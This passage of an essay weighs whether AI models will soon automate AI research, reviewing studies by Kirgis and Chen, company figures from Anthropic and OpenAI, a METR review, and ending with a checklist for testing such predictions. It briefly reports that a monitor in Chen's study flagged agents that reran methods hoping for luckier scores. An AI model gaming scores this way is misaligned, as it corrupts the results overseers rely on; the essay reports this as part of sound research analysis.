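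Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its developer's own harness and saw nearly all the same weaknesses, which makes a faulty harness a less likely explanation. They couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic restricts the model's abilities in AI research.

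### What the companies report

Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. Mint explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

The company calculated these figures from its own Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method for such measurements and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-produced work.

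OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Among successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, the agent needed no help after receiving the task in somewhat less than half, and people intervened at least once in the rest. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

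METR came closest to an outside check in November, when it published a review of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them, with signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

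All of this is compatible with the prediction so far, but it also shows that the prediction matters less than people on either side might assume. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Anyone who hopes the need for human direction will keep progress slow needs a separate argument.

### Do models lack research judgement?

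The barrier people propose most often is research judgement, which means knowing which questions are worth asking, how much evidence is enough and when to give up on an approach.

In the autumn of 2025, anyone who thought models had no such judgement should have predicted that models couldn't choose the next step in a research project better than researchers could, and that agents would do worse when nobody gave them a direction. Both predictions look wrong. Anthropic compared the next steps that models and people chose in research sessions. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs did about equally well.

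A defender can amend the premise. In both cases people had already set up the project, and Chen's agents got a score after every attempt. Perhaps models lack the judgement that a researcher needs when no score shows whether the work is making progress.

How Kirgis's agents behaved fits this amended premise well. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But one agent, which had planned to explore for 42 hours, settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours on thin evidence, and wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious problems, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

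Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with more papers and stronger models. If the amended premise is right, the original authors should keep rejecting the results for much the same reasons, however good the engineering gets. The premise would be wrong if authors accepted four papers out of ten and the agents in the logs abandoned failed approaches without being told to.

The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, which is one reason to doubt that this barrier is permanent. If they can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in training, and models' judgement might improve as their mathematics did. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Testing the same reviewers on a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers would show whether they can tell the difference.

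### Can models learn from their own projects?

Human researchers get better with each project, but a model's weights stay fixed while it works. Byrnes's argument about imitation gives a reason to think that notes can't fully make up for that.

A year ago, this reason, stated without qualification, would have ruled out a long series of attempts in which an agent builds on earlier ones. Chen's agents produced such a series. Every attempt began in a fresh session, and the agent knew about earlier ones only from a file of notes and a forum that it shared with the other agents. Scores still rose steadily. When the researchers removed the forum, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They compared only one run with the forum and one without, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

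Notes don't always help, though. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which Epoch AI researchers let leading models keep notes on a complex board game. After 30 games the models were no better at it.

These results are compatible if a list of methods and scores is enough for picking the next thing to try, but learning to play well requires new ways of seeing the position. The reason then narrows to the claim that notes can tell a model what has worked but can't make it a better researcher.

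Researchers could test this by giving two copies of the same model a series of ten related projects in an unfamiliar area. One copy would keep everything it had written, and the other would get only a table of earlier results. If the narrower reason is correct, the first copy should not improve more than the second. If specialists who didn't know which copy was which rated the first copy's later projects clearly higher, the reason would be wrong.

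Even if this reason holds up, it applies only while a model's weights stay fixed. In another part of Chen's study, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on a set of behavioural tests to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This shows that a model can improve another model by changing its weights, though it isn't an example of a model learning to do research. The prediction covers systems that developers retrain, so this reason can't support it alone.

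### Are the results too costly to check?

The third reason is that models improve fastest on tasks where a program can check their answers, but confirming a promising idea in AI research may take an expensive training run or years of further work.

In its simplest form, this reason would have ruled out progress on anything that lacks an exact test. Nobody has an exact test for deception, but Chen's agents made progress on it using approximate tests that were easy to run. The improvements mostly carried over to open-ended conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

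The sceptic's remaining prediction is that progress will be uneven, and the evidence so far supports it. Opus 4.8 did very well when it could get a score after half an hour of training, and badly when the only judgment that counted was an expert's after six days. The studies also differ in difficulty, since beating ideas that nobody could revise is easier than writing a good NeurIPS paper. Relying on scores also makes cheating a problem. Chen's monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

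If the reason is correct, agents can't learn to make good decisions about large problems by training on small ones. To test that, an agent and a group of senior researchers could each look at the same 40 small experiments and choose the ten ideas most likely to work in a full-sized training run. If the agent's choices succeeded as often as the researchers', and it had never trained on the outcomes of full-sized runs, the barrier would no longer exist.

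However, expensive results are a problem for people too, and they still learn to do research. The sceptic has to add that models need far more examples than people do. Suppose, for illustration, that a model needed expert verdicts on 100,000 projects. At $3,000 a project, the agents would cost $300 million. Two days of review for each project, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, would cost another $240 million and take about 900 working years. The experiments would cost extra. A large AI company could afford this, although finding the reviewers would be difficult. So the expense is a practical limit, and it would shrink if models needed fewer examples.

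### The strongest version that survives

None of the three reasons is enough alone, but the parts that survived the backward test fit together:

> Seeing how research turns out teaches models, as it teaches people, which questions to pursue and when to give up. Reliable verdicts on research are slow and expensive, and models need many more of them than people do. Training on tasks that can be scored quickly makes models better engineers and better at raising scores, but these gains don't carry over to open-ended questions. Keeping notes doesn't make up for having too few verdicts. So larger models trained mainly on such tasks will still need people to choose their questions and tell them when they have failed.

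This argument explains both why the agents succeeded in Chen's study and why they failed in Kirgis's, and researchers could test it within a year by looking for results it rules out. It supports the claim "not by scale alone".

The argument doesn't support "never", because it gives no reason why developers couldn't buy more expert verdicts, train on verdicts from AI reviewers, or find a method that learns from fewer examples. A defender of "never" would have to rule out all of these, along with methods nobody has thought of.

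It also doesn't support "not soon" without an estimate of how long those solutions will take. The present gap is a fair reason to bet against success in the next few months, but the speed of change makes the bet riskier over longer periods. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, although Infobae notes that METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

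The weakest part of the argument is the claim that nothing carries over from training on problems with checkable answers to open-ended research. Before their main runs, Kirgis and colleagues tried both projects with the model's reasoning turned off, and the results were much worse. The agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers that the researchers found inscrutable. Models learn to reason at length largely by training on checkable problems, so some of the benefit of that training has probably already reached open-ended research, though not enough to produce a good paper. The sceptic's case will become much stronger if the grades stay at one or two out of six over several generations of models while engineering scores keep rising, and hard to defend if the grades creep up to three and then four.

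### What someone who predicts success owes

An optimist has to say which link in that argument is wrong and give evidence. Rising numbers aren't enough if they measure something else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. That is impressive progress, but it is little evidence of whether models can choose what to research.

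Anthropic's 26% figure has a similar problem. It could rise to 90% while the share of fully autonomous work stayed at zero, because a person still writes the prompt for everything that Claude leads. An optimist who relies on this trend should explain why Claude will go from leading work that a person prompts to working fully autonomously.

The same goes for human intervention. People intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, so an agent would almost never finish a three-week project of 20 such tasks alone. To have an even chance, it would need to complete each task without help 96.6% of the time. This assumes the tasks are independent, and some interventions may have been convenient rather than necessary, so the agent's chances are probably better. But the optimist should be able to show that the rate of intervention is falling, including on longer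 tasks.

Finally, someone who gives a date should say what will count as missing it. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) says this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, while OpenAI says it would work under human supervision. OpenAI could therefore announce that it had met its target without refuting the prediction. The 20-project test would settle whether the prediction was right, and either side could pay for it.

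### A checklist

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Which systems does the prediction cover? | The class shrinks whenever a new system succeeds |
| What exactly is the capability? | Two people could watch the same result and disagree about whether it counts |
| What is the bar, and who judges it? | Most competent people would fail it, or the developer does the judging |
| What time and budget does it allow? | The evidence comes from one date and one budget, but the conclusion covers all of them |
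| Is the claim "impossible", "unaffordable", "not by scale alone" or "not soon"? | The evidence is for one of these and the conclusion is another |
| What can models already do, and who measured it? | The description leaves out their best results, or accepts a company's figures about itself without a check |
| Could recall or a flaw in the test explain those results? | Nobody has said in advance what a real success would look like |
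| What is the barrier, and why did it allow the progress so far? | The only evidence for the barrier is that models currently fail |
| What would the same reason have ruled out a year ago? | Models have since done it, and only the conclusion has changed |
| Why can't training, tools or money remove the barrier? | The argument covers only today's methods or a model with fixed weights |
| Do people face the same barrier? | They do, and they manage anyway |
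| What does the reason rule out next, and by when? | No result in the next two years could count against it |
| What does the other side have to explain? | The critic has to justify everything, while the optimist only has to extend a line on a graph |
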